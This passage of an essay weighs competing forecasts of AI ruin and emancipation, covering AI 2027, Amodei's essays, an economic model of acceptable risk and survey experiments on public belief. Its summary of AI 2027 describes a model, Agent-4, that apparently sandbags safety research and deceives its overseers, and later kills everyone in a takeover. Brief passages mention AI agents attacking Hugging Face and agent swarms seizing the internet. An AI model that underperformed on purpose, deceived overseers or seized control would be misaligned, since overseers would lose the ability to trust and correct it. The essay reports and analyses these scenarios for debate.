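A failed prediction also counts more against a confident forecaster than against a cautious one. Suppose that in 1945 one person had put the chance of a nuclear war at 10 per cent a year and another had put it at 1 per cent. The chance of no such war in the 81 years since would be about 1 in 5,000 if the first estimate were right and 44 per cent if the second were, so the absence of war hardly counts against the second forecaster.

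Some predicted catastrophes did not happen, partly because people believed the warnings. Common Dreams' *Trump, Nukes, AI, and Civilizational Suicide* reports that nuclear war was the American public's top concern in 1985, shortly before Reagan and Gorbachev began to agree on arms control. Other fears were partly right. People in 1932 who feared that another war would end civilisation were wrong about that, but the next war killed at least 60 million people.

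It also matters which predictions go on the list. *Existential Risk?*, a newsletter article by a sceptic who says he wants to keep an open mind, mentions past fears that novels would corrupt the young, lifts would cause brain fever and recorded sound would harm babies. Those fears have almost nothing in common with the argument about AI except that they were fears of something new. Somebody else could list failed reassurances instead. Simeone quotes Russell's favourite example, in which the physicist Ernest Rutherford confidently dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

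A history of false alarms is therefore a good reason not to trust a warning merely because it is forceful. That history matters less once someone has examined the particular mechanism behind the warning. But earlier predictions of disaster also described mechanisms, and some of them looked convincing. Ehrlich was right that population was growing fast, but he wrongly assumed that farmers and scientists would not respond in time. New varieties of wheat and rice soon raised harvests.

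People usually respond to a danger better than forecasters expect when they have time, so the most relevant claim for AI is that nobody would get a second try. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that people would not have that time with AI, and a list of past mistakes can't settle whether they are right.

### Is ruin the default?

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* proposes testing arguments about extinction by replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and seeing whether the claim becomes more plausible. For example, AI could help someone design a deadly virus, but it could also help design a vaccine against it.

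The test works well against writers who list only the harms a powerful technology might cause, because they assume a direction without arguing for it, much as optimists do when they list only cures. It works less well where the good and bad uses differ in some important way. For example, a virus can spread without the trials, factories and deliveries that a vaccine needs. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators authorised it only in December, after trials.

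Yudkowsky and Soares also give a reason for expecting AI to be harmful. They argue that far more possible aims leave people out than include them, so an AI that saved humanity would need aims from a very small part of the range. This argument depends mostly on their premise about training, because developers don't pick an AI's aims at random, and every round of training pushes the system towards behaviour that people like. If that push is strong, as Pope thinks, the number of terrible possibilities matters very little.

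Critics of present harm can come to assume that harm is the usual result. Scandals lead to inquiries and newspaper articles, while a benefits system that pays the right people on time is rarely investigated. A collection of scandals proves that institutions do serious harm with software, but gives little idea of how often, or of how many people similar software helps. But the critics' demands don't depend on that balance, because a woman who receives a false debt notice needs someone to appeal to even if the system is right about most of her neighbours.

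People who fear a concentration of power make the weakest assumption. They need to believe only that nobody can tell in advance which presidents or company heads would become dictators, even if most would not.

A cautionary account need not assume a default outcome. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that understanding the world more deeply gives people more power both to improve it and to damage it, and asks how a civilisation can supply enough safety to keep flourishing. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, warned in November 2026 that people could lose control of superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that he "strongly" believed a good future was possible but thought it would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

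For Wang, the default is what companies will do if nothing changes, and people can change that course. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an outcome that people can prevent, as the "if" at the start of their title suggests. In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mounk says that when he interviewed Soares, he found him too pessimistic about the technology and surprisingly optimistic about politics. A ban would have to hold in every country until somebody solved the alignment problem, while the computers needed to violate the ban became cheaper.

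## Emancipation and ruin in the same story

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the forerunner of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute because he wanted superintelligence to arrive sooner. He now expects superintelligence to kill everyone, but he still thinks a superintelligence with the right aims would be wonderful. Many others who write about transformative AI hold a similar pair of beliefs. Altman promises abundance, yet in 2023 he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

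Scholars and journalists have tried to explain why emancipation and ruin so often appear together. Some trace both to a single loss of control, some to religion, and some to money. A simpler possible explanation is that the promise and the threat are both real. A system with enough knowledge of biology to cure diseases would also have the knowledge to cause them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives roughly this explanation when he compares AI's capacity for good and ill with that of the human mind. The other explanations are useful only if they account for something this one doesn't, such as why the narratives describe such extreme outcomes and so few moderate ones.

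### Losing mastery

Simon argues that people expect to start the process and then lose control of it. They expect machines to gain powers as humans lose them, until nobody can follow what happens next. This loss of mastery makes the prospect frightening, but the promise also depends on it, because transhumanists hope for something better than human, and people can't foresee or direct what exceeds them.

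He illustrates this with Fukuyama and Bostrom, who disagree about which part of the story is bad. Fukuyama fears that biotechnology will alter human nature and begin a "posthuman" stage of history. Bostrom hopes to escape the limits of human nature, so he has to locate the threat in the extinction of intelligent life, whether human or posthuman.

Simon concludes that even the remnants of utopian thought now look "inherently dystopian". Thomas More described the houses, laws and working hours of his Utopia, so readers could decide whether they wanted to live there, but anyone who hopes for a superhuman future has to accept it without knowing what life in it would be like.

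In *Utopia Without Us?*, Simon (2020) asked whether a world without people could be a utopia, and warned that not regarding extinction as bad is different from regarding it as good. The title of his chapter *Utopias of Extinction* (2025) joins utopia and extinction. Land, who looks forward to a future without humans, could be said to have such a utopia, unlike someone who is merely indifferent to extinction.

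If Simon is right, accounts in which machines gain more control should contain more of both promise and threat. This is broadly what we find. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge, and they predict neither paradise nor extinction. An account that promised great benefits with people still in control would count against Simon's claim, as would one that predicted a loss of control but promised no benefits.

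A patient who takes a cancer drug discovered by AI gives up no more mastery than one who takes penicillin without knowing how it works. Simon groups climate change with AI and nuclear war in a "triad of cataclysm". He describes climate change as nature taking over a process that people began, but hardly anyone expects it to set them free. His account therefore explains the fear of AI better than the hope, which also requires a machine that does something people want.

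### An old religious pattern

The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci offers a different explanation in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compares popular books by roboticists and futurists, such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, the writers feel trapped in a flawed world and expect a radical break, followed by a new world and new bodies. Paul told the Christians of Corinth that the dead would rise in bodies that do not decay, and Moravec expected people to move their minds into machines. The ancient writers relied on God to bring about the change, while the modern ones rely on evolution and accelerating progress.

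In this pattern, upheaval comes before the new world. The Book of Revelation has plagues and war before the new Jerusalem. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis similarly predicted that billions would die in a war between people who want to build godlike machines and people who want to stop them.

Geraci's account helps explain why these stories leave out moderate outcomes, since Revelation has none either. The account fits Moravec and de Garis well, but more recent warnings less well. In Revelation, ruin and salvation both happen, to different people, and the result is certain, whereas in most current AI stories everybody shares one fate or the other, and people can still choose which. This is closer to the Book of Jonah, in which the prophet tells Nineveh that it has forty days left, the people repent and the city survives.

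A fair test of Geraci's explanation would compare writers from different religious backgrounds. If people raised with little exposure to biblical religion told the two-outcome story just as often, the explanation would look much weaker. Even a clear religious origin wouldn't make the story false, just as naming the first nuclear test Trinity didn't stop the bomb from working.

### Stories that pay

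In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker argues that stories of technological doom and stories of technological salvation serve the same interests. Both assume that AI will soon be immensely powerful, which attracts investors and makes the people who build it seem like the most important people in history. Both also make today's problems look small.

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the psychologist Gary Marcus makes a similar charge against AI 2027, calling such texts "practically marketing materials" for companies that need to raise huge sums. Quartz describes Amodei as warning the world from "a podium built out of venture capital". When he called for a slowdown in September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

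A company's warning that its AI could kill everyone can work as advertising, because an AI capable of overpowering governments would presumably also be good at ordinary work such as accounting. Tobacco companies, which spent decades denying that cigarettes did harm, couldn't advertise this way because causing cancer doesn't make a cigarette a better product.

Interests don't determine the story, because people with the same interests tell different ones. Andreessen and Huang both profit from AI but dismiss the talk of doom. Some of the most worried people also gave something up. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of AI 2027, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. Becker's argument is more convincing as an account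 of which stories get money and attention. Marcus, for example, complains that popular podcasts promoted AI 2027 and wouldn't let him reply.

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its essays are. In November 2026 Anthropic committed to delaying a large training run by six weeks and, as an experiment, to waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the first measure would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low. The second, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Anthropic has made some sacrifice, but so far not one large enough to settle the argument about its motives.

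### AI 2027: one decision, two endings

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tell both stories from the same starting point. Their stated goal for the scenario, published in April 2025, was "predictive accuracy". They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, collected comments from more than 100 people, and had Scott Alexander rewrite the text for readability. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but each of them thought it more likely than not that AGI would take longer.

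The plot follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up its own research. By the autumn of 2027 its best model, Agent-4, does much of that research. Training has rewarded Agent-4 for finishing difficult tasks, but for honesty only where somebody could check. Researchers then notice that it does better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been deliberately doing that research badly. Probes of its internals also suggest that it often processes ideas about deception, though these probes give false alarms.

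In *AI 2027*, a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 or go back to a weaker model while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The evidence is frightening but inconclusive, and the people deciding would lose a great deal of power by slowing down.

- *Race.* The committee carries on. Agent-4 and its successors spread through the government and the armed forces, where they seem to perform superbly. Once there are enough robots to run the economy, the AI releases a biological weapon that kills everyone.
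- *Slowdown.* The committee brings in outside researchers and switches to a design whose reasoning people can read. They make breakthroughs in alignment and build a superintelligence that obeys the committee. It strikes a deal with China's misaligned AI, the economy booms and rockets leave for space.

The race ending came first, though it wasn't planned, and the other was written afterward to show a more hopeful possibility. A reader who sees two buttons on a website could easily take them for equally likely outcomes.

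Besides the right decision, the good ending requires alignment research to succeed within months, the committee to use its enormous power kindly, and China's AI to accept the deal. If each of these three had a 70 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the right decision would lead to the good ending only about a third of the time. Even then, the public would depend on the committee's goodwill, as a slave depends on the goodwill of a kind master.

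In early 2026 the AI Futures Project checked its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on quantitative measures at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. Averaging over categories of prediction gives 58 to 66 per cent. Counting each prediction separately, which the group considers less reliable, gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent.

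At 65 per cent of the pace, an event the scenario placed 21 months after publication would come after about 32 months, and one placed at 32 months would come after about 49. The progression from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the story, would then last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would delay it further. By November 2026 they were again forecasting that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

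This self-assessment was unusually open and gives readers some reason to take the authors' dates seriously. But it covered only the pace of change in 2025, so both endings could still be wrong even if every date is right.

### Amodei's hopes and warnings

Amodei covers the promise and the threat of AI in separate essays. In January 2026 he followed the hopeful *Machines of Loving Grace* with *The Adolescence of Technology*, which compares humanity to a teenager about to receive "almost unimaginable power". He asks what a national security adviser would worry about if a new country suddenly appeared with 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel prizewinner. He lists five worries: the country might have hostile aims, terrorists might use it, a dictator might control it, it might put everyone else out of work, or the speed of change might destabilise the world in other ways.

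He also tells readers to avoid "doomerism". By this he means both the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and a quasi-religious way of thinking about the risks. He blames sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 for a backlash that left politicians interested mainly in AI's opportunities. His own essay also uses religious language, calling the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". But he admits he may be wrong about the pace and the dangers, and he thinks that if people act carefully, "our odds are good".

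The most important disagreement is over his reply to people who think misalignment is almost certain. He says they assume that an AI will pursue one narrow goal with total consistency. He argues that in practice models learn many humanlike characters from human writing, and later training mostly selects among these. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, liked much of the essay but had serious reservations. A commenter on the LessWrong version of his review objected that single-mindedness is a conclusion pessimists have argued for carefully, not a hidden assumption.

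One such argument appears in AI 2027, where OpenBrain trains a helpful and honest character, and then months of training on long, difficult tasks gradually wear that character away. Both sides can therefore accept that today's models have humanlike characters. They disagree about whether those characters will survive much more training of this kind. Researchers can partly test this by examining a model at successive stages of training.

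By September, Amodei wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He proposes permanent outside evaluators inside AI companies, then limits agreed among companies in democracies, and then an attempt to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the alignment of such weak models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that even "an extra year or two" could now greatly reduce the danger.

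In the November sequel he objects to people who picture AI as a roll of "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. With the right choices, he writes, people can make the risks "very small". This is compatible with the 25 per cent chance of a very bad result that he gave in 2025. Suppose there is an even chance that people will choose well, and that the chance of disaster is 2 per cent if they do and 48 per cent if they don't. The overall risk is then 25 per cent. His claim is much less comforting to anyone who doubts that people will choose well.

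Lifland thinks Amodei makes the problem sound too easy. He thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. The United States isn't nearly that far ahead of China, so the slowdown would probably have to be international. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate, whereas Amodei considers stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable. Much of the disagreement depends on how long alignment research will take, which is hard to estimate because nobody has finished it.

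Other critics think Amodei exaggerates the danger, or distrust his reasons for describing it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took the September essay for a marketing ploy before the share sale, and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. These complaints are about motives, and Amodei's warning could be correct even if it is self-interested.

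Amodei's timetable is more open to the charge of exaggeration. He wrote in January that if the current trend continued, AI would surpass people at "essentially everything" within a few years. Even if it did, the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would slow many of its effects. In September he worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Readers can check that claim in September 2027, but it will be hard to score because he said only that a swarm *could* do this. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the January essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

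### How much risk is growth worth?

Most of these writers never say how much risk the promised benefits would justify. The Stanford economist Charles Jones addresses that question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, and each year of using it brings a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Jones asks when people should stop using AI, assuming they can stop at any time, keep what they have gained and face no further risk.

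Let *u(c)* be the wellbeing a person gets from a year of life at consumption *c*, let *u′(c)* be the wellbeing that one extra unit of consumption adds, and let *g* be the growth rate and *δ* the yearly risk. One more year of AI adds about *g × c × u′(c)* to wellbeing, but it also brings a chance *δ* of losing *u(c)* altogether. Continuing is worth it as long as the gain is larger than the expected loss:

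g × c × u′(c) > δ × u(c)

Dividing both sides by *δ × c × u′(c)* gives:

g / δ > v(c), where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

Here *v(c)* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today. Since *g/δ* is 10, people should start using AI. But *v* rises as they get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them. They should stop when *v* reaches 10.

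How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With *logarithmic utility*, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Economists use a number, γ, to describe utility that flattens faster than this. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much wellbeing as the one before, and when γ is 3, it adds a quarter as much.

| Utility | When to stop | Consumption by then | Chance of extinction by then |
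|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | After 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Flattens faster (γ = 2) | After 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4% |
| Flattens faster still (γ = 3) | After 2.4 years | 1.3 times | 2% |

People in the first row accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. People in the second row face the same technology but stop after a few years, because their wellbeing has a ceiling. If life today scores 6, unlimited wealth would raise it only to 7, so they would refuse that wealth if the risk of extinction were above 14 per cent. The enormous wealth that optimists promise may therefore be worth little to people who already live comfortably.

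People should accept more risk if AI would also lengthen their lives, because a second forty years can be as good as the first, whereas extra consumption usually adds less and less. With γ at 2, they should accept a risk of up to 13 per cent in a single gamble that would make them ten times richer, and up to 57 per cent if AI would also double their remaining years from 40 to 80. With logarithmic utility the two figures are 28 and 64 per cent, so the choice of utility function matters much less when lives also lengthen. These figures do not discount later years. Jones does discount the future, which lowers the thresholds, but he also finds that people should accept far more risk when AI cuts mortality.

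Amodei's complaint about cosmic dice applies here, since the model takes the yearly risk as given. Safety research could lower that risk, but safer AI is worth using for longer, so the total risk people accept can rise. If engineers halved the risk to 0.5 per cent a year, people with γ at 2 should use AI for 11 years instead of 4.5, and their total risk would rise slightly, from 4.4 to 5.3 per cent.

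The simple version also leaves out people not yet born, and counting them would make extinction far worse. It assumes that everyone has the same income and would make the same choice about the gamble, though an 80-year-old with cancer and a healthy child would want very different things. It also allows only two outcomes, in which people either die or survive and become richer.

### What the two endings leave out

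Many other futures are possible, including some that the AI 2027 team has described itself:

- *Comfort without power.* A small group controls the strongest AI and keeps everyone else well fed, perhaps permanently.
- *Freedom for some.* One country cures most cancers, while another loses the industries that employed its people.
- *Disaster and recovery.* An AI-assisted attack kills a million people, and governments then regulate AI as strictly as aircraft.
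- *Long rivalry.* AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind, so no single company dominates.
- *Long delay.* In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.
- *Slow spread.* AI changes most jobs over several decades, with many local gains and losses, as the normal-technology view suggests.

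The AI Futures Project presents the 2040 scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, and says it worked through events step by step to avoid relying on abstractions "like doom or utopia". One reader noted that the scenario omits a branch in which the American government takes over the AI companies. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* offers officials varied scenarios for testing their policies, though it describes futures without major disruption as unlikely.

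People who defend the two-outcome story can answer that these middle positions wouldn't last. The best version of this argument draws on AI 2027. Superintelligent systems would be so useful that people would deploy them everywhere, and the systems' goals would then largely decide what happens. People can tolerate a slightly misaligned system while it is weak enough to correct, but as it grows stronger, they either fix it in time or lose the ability to. Rival countries can't stay in the middle either, because the one behind has to make a deal, fight or in effect surrender. Anyone who gains full control of such systems could use them to keep it.

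On this view, the lasting outcomes are like holes in a golf course, and the ball keeps rolling until it drops into one. Even a small yearly chance of reaching a lasting outcome makes one likely eventually, provided that the chance doesn't shrink. If worlds in the middle each have a 5 per cent chance per year, only about 8 per cent of them will still be in the middle after 50 years.

This is a strong argument that some outcomes would be permanent, but it doesn't show that there are only two, or that one is excellent and the other is ruin. A committee that kept everyone comfortable and powerless forever would also be a stable outcome, for the reason AI 2027 gives in its claim about total control. The yearly chance might also shrink. Governments have lived with nuclear weapons for eight decades, and treaties and hotlines have reduced some of the dangers, though AI, unlike nuclear weapons, might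 improve itself.

Some writers define catastrophe in a way that leaves no middle ground between emancipation and ruin. Bostrom counts the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction. By that standard, a million years of contented life on Earth might count as a catastrophe if people could otherwise have settled the galaxy. There may be good reasons to rank futures that way, but most people who hear that AI could end in catastrophe won't picture that kind of future.

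The length of the middle also matters to anyone living in it. With the same 5 per cent yearly chance, about half of such worlds would still be in the middle after 14 years. A student choosing a career, or a government deciding how to tax AI companies, would need to know what those years might be like, even if one of the extreme endings eventually arrived.

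## How forecasts affect what people believe and do

A student who reads that AI will soon do all office work may drop her accounting course before any office has changed. Forecasts can affect what readers believe, what governments and investors do, and whether the predicted event happens. Researchers have measured some of the effects on belief. Claims about the effects on actions and events rest mostly on history and argument, partly because nobody can observe what would have happened without the forecasts.

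### What experiments show about belief

Critics who focus on AI's present harms often say that talk of extinction distracts people from them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim on 10,800 people in three survey experiments with preregistered hypotheses. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

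Some participants read five headlines about AI's existential risks, each with a short opening text. Others read about AI's immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would see different content in the same tone.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first study, ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came in the second study, where readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result just missed the usual threshold for significance after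 an adjustment for the number of tests. In the larger third study, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many at the 5 per cent level should produce three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect.

This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make individual readers care less about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a survey respondent can rate both dangers nine out of ten, while a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, research funding and regulators' attention.

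Longer texts can also change opinions in one sitting. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, these readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether humans might lose control of AI showed no clear change, although the articles were about a closely related subject. The evidence that views on AI's effect on society changed is very strong, since the data fit a change about 147,000 times better than no change. That ratio doesn't measure how large the change was. The result on safety testing is less certain because readers answered different questions about it before and after the reading, always in the same order, so part of the drop may come from the questions.

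Another 718 participants read neutral descriptions of AI systems. One version said that nobody fully understands "how they think", while another referred to the mechanisms behind the models. The wording made little or no difference to most answers, including how much people blamed developers when something went wrong. Rehak's worry that phrases like "how they think" hide the responsible companies may still be right over years of exposure, but one reading session didn't produce that effect.

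People's views on what governments should do seem easier to change than their own willingness to act. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI by an invented politician, or no statement. In the group that read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how the other groups differed from that group, in percentage points.

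| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

The pessimistic statement had the largest effect on opinion but did not make people more willing to sign anything. The balanced statement made people want more policy but less willing to sign. Only about 3 per cent of the sample signed a petition online. The statements mostly persuaded people who started with the opposite view, so they tended to bring the two sides closer. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, the differences in policy views had disappeared.

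A forecast's date seems to matter even less than its tone. The political scientists Anil Menon and BaoBao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults, telling some that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, and others by 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the nearer dates generally did not increase people's worry about losing jobs or their support for a basic income, retraining or limits on automation. Reading any of the three forecasts raised concern somewhat, compared with reading none, but did not change policy preferences. The survey took place in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, and many readers may have found 2026 hard to believe. Even so, most readers may hardly notice the difference between 2027 and 2030, which forecasters can spend months debating.

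Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) report an exception to these weak effects on policy views in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. Americans who read about AI's benefits for the environment became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that try to influence opinion or policy on AI, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that people respond more to nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Their jobs give them an interest both in finding out what works and in showing that their own approach does.

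### How promises become obligations

A forecast may have an effect even if it persuades only a few investors and ministers. Sociologists have studied how this happens with new technologies, in a field usually called the *sociology of expectations*. In *Promising Technology* (1993), Harro van Lente described a common sequence. Engineers present a technical possibility as a promise. Funders who accept the promise give them money and time, and the engineers then have to deliver. Rivals join in because they risk falling behind if they ignore the promise. Eventually everyone in the field feels obliged to pursue what began as one group's hope.

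Computer chips are the standard example of a forecast helping to bring about what it predicts. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. From the 1990s the American chip industry published roadmaps of what its suppliers would need to have ready and when. A company that made lenses for printing circuits could lose its customers if its next lens came two years late. Moore's law held for decades partly because thousands of firms planned around it, though physics still limited how small transistors could be.

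Unmet promises can also cost a field funding. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told a British research council that AI research had fallen far short of what researchers had promised, and British funding for the field then dropped sharply.

The same sequence appears in AI today. A company that raises money on the promise of a machine that can do most office work has to buy the chips to build it, then find customers whose payments will cover the cost. Slowing down becomes difficult, even for a chief executive who would like to. But van Lente's account doesn't measure how much of the investment comes from forecasts and how much from products people already pay for, and nobody has separated the two convincingly.

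### The race narrative

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh separated the dangers of talking about an AI race from the dangers of running one and of somebody winning it. They argued that talk alone could do harm by making governments feel insecure, discouraging them from cooperating and tempting developers to skimp on safety. They proposed describing AI instead as a shared undertaking with benefits for everyone.

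Their worry has a precedent. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the autumn of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by the end of the decade the Soviet Union had built more than 1,000 long-range missiles. The imaginary gap made restraint politically difficult, though it was not the only reason for the build-up.

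Much of what Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared has since happened. The American government restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued there was little evidence that China's leaders were trying to be first to superintelligence. Race rhetoric may have played a smaller part than he suggests, since the two countries would probably have competed over chips and weapons without it. It also matters whether a race narrative is true, since a false one can start a race and a government that dismissed a real race could lose it.

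People who see AI development as a race can still favor restraint. Amodei takes the rivalry seriously, yet he has also proposed seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. The race narrative's effect on policy may depend on whether people think the race should be won or ended.

### Does talk of catastrophe strengthen AI companies?

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes the broadest version of the argument that warnings serve the people who issue them. He argues that executives who say their product might destroy humanity become its "reluctant guardians", a role that requires enormous amounts of capital, little regulation and control by a few people. Every company can justify speed by pointing to a less careful rival. Investors stop asking about profits, because ordinary measures of business seem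 irrelevant to humanity's last invention. Meanwhile, warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm dictates and moderators who look at abuse all day drop out of the discussion.

One of O'Sullivan's main examples is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the board tried to dismiss Altman because it doubted his candour. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. O'Sullivan reasonably concludes that the company's mission gave way to profit. But the episode shows the power of money and of employees who could leave, and neither side won by warning about extinction.

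His other main evidence is about government priorities. He points out that President Biden's executive order put its strictest duties on developers of very large models, and that Britain set up a taskforce to study extreme risks, while laws on surveillance at work lagged behind. This supports his complaint about priorities, but it fits less well with the claim that catastrophe talk frees companies from oversight, because the order's strictest duties fell on the companies he has in mind. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 in the name of innovation and American leadership.

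*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument that talk of extinction attracts investment in AI and so hinders action on present harms. People who make this argument often observe that the talk and the investment grew at the same time. A simpler explanation, according to the paper, is that ChatGPT attracted interest and investment, and that people then worried more about extinction because companies were developing and releasing AI faster. Even if the talk did bring in money, more money for AI would not by itself stop a government from acting on present harms.

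Events in 2026 have given defenders of the warnings more examples to cite. A Californian law that took effect in January requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with revenues above $500 million, so it does little to protect those companies from smaller competitors. Anthropic has agreed to delay a large training run. Senator Sanders uses the warnings against the industry and wants a moratorium on new data centres, which investors in data centres are unlikely to want.

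O'Sullivan could reply that these measures have burdened the companies little so far. The Californian law mostly asks for documents, and Anthropic chose the length of its own delay. A slowdown agreed among the leading companies might also protect their lead. Companies can use the warnings to raise money, and people who want to restrain the companies can use them to argue for rules. One way to judge which effect is larger is to check whether the companies lobby for or against each law that follows the warnings.

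### Inevitability as a frame

O'Sullivan also accuses the industry of manufacturing a sense of inevitability. For decades, he writes, forecasters have put human-level AI five to twenty years away, which is soon enough to justify investing now but too far off for them to be held to account in the near term. That complaint applies less well to current forecasts. In November 2026, after having pushed its dates back, the AI Futures Project again forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, which readers will soon be able to check.

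Both hopeful and fearful forecasts can present the future as inevitable, meaning that people can't steer it. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares texts by Yudkowsky's institute, Andreessen and the DAIR Institute, and finds determinism in all three. Yudkowsky's institute describes a threshold beyond which control will be impossible, Andreessen expects free markets and technology to bring prosperity, and DAIR describes AI as a product of existing power. The comparison is useful, but it stretches the word "determinism". Yudkowsky's institute wants a ban and DAIR wants communities to resist, which would make little sense if they thought the outcome was fixed. Unlike a forecast that something will happen regardless, a forecast that it will happen unless people stop it doesn't imply that trying is pointless.

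People sometimes change the course of a technology. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* classifies the ways individuals and groups defy the story that AI is inevitable. O'Sullivan's examples include unions that have negotiated over the software that manages their members, and Indigenous organisations in Canada and New Zealand that insist on collective control of data about their communities. These cases are evidence against strong inevitability, but they don't show how much the story of inevitability discourages everyone else. Researchers seem not to have tested that directly. They could do so quite easily by giving two groups the same forecast of AI's future capabilities, presenting it to one as certain and to the other as dependent on decisions still to come, and comparing what each group is willing to do.

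### Forecasts that change their own outcome

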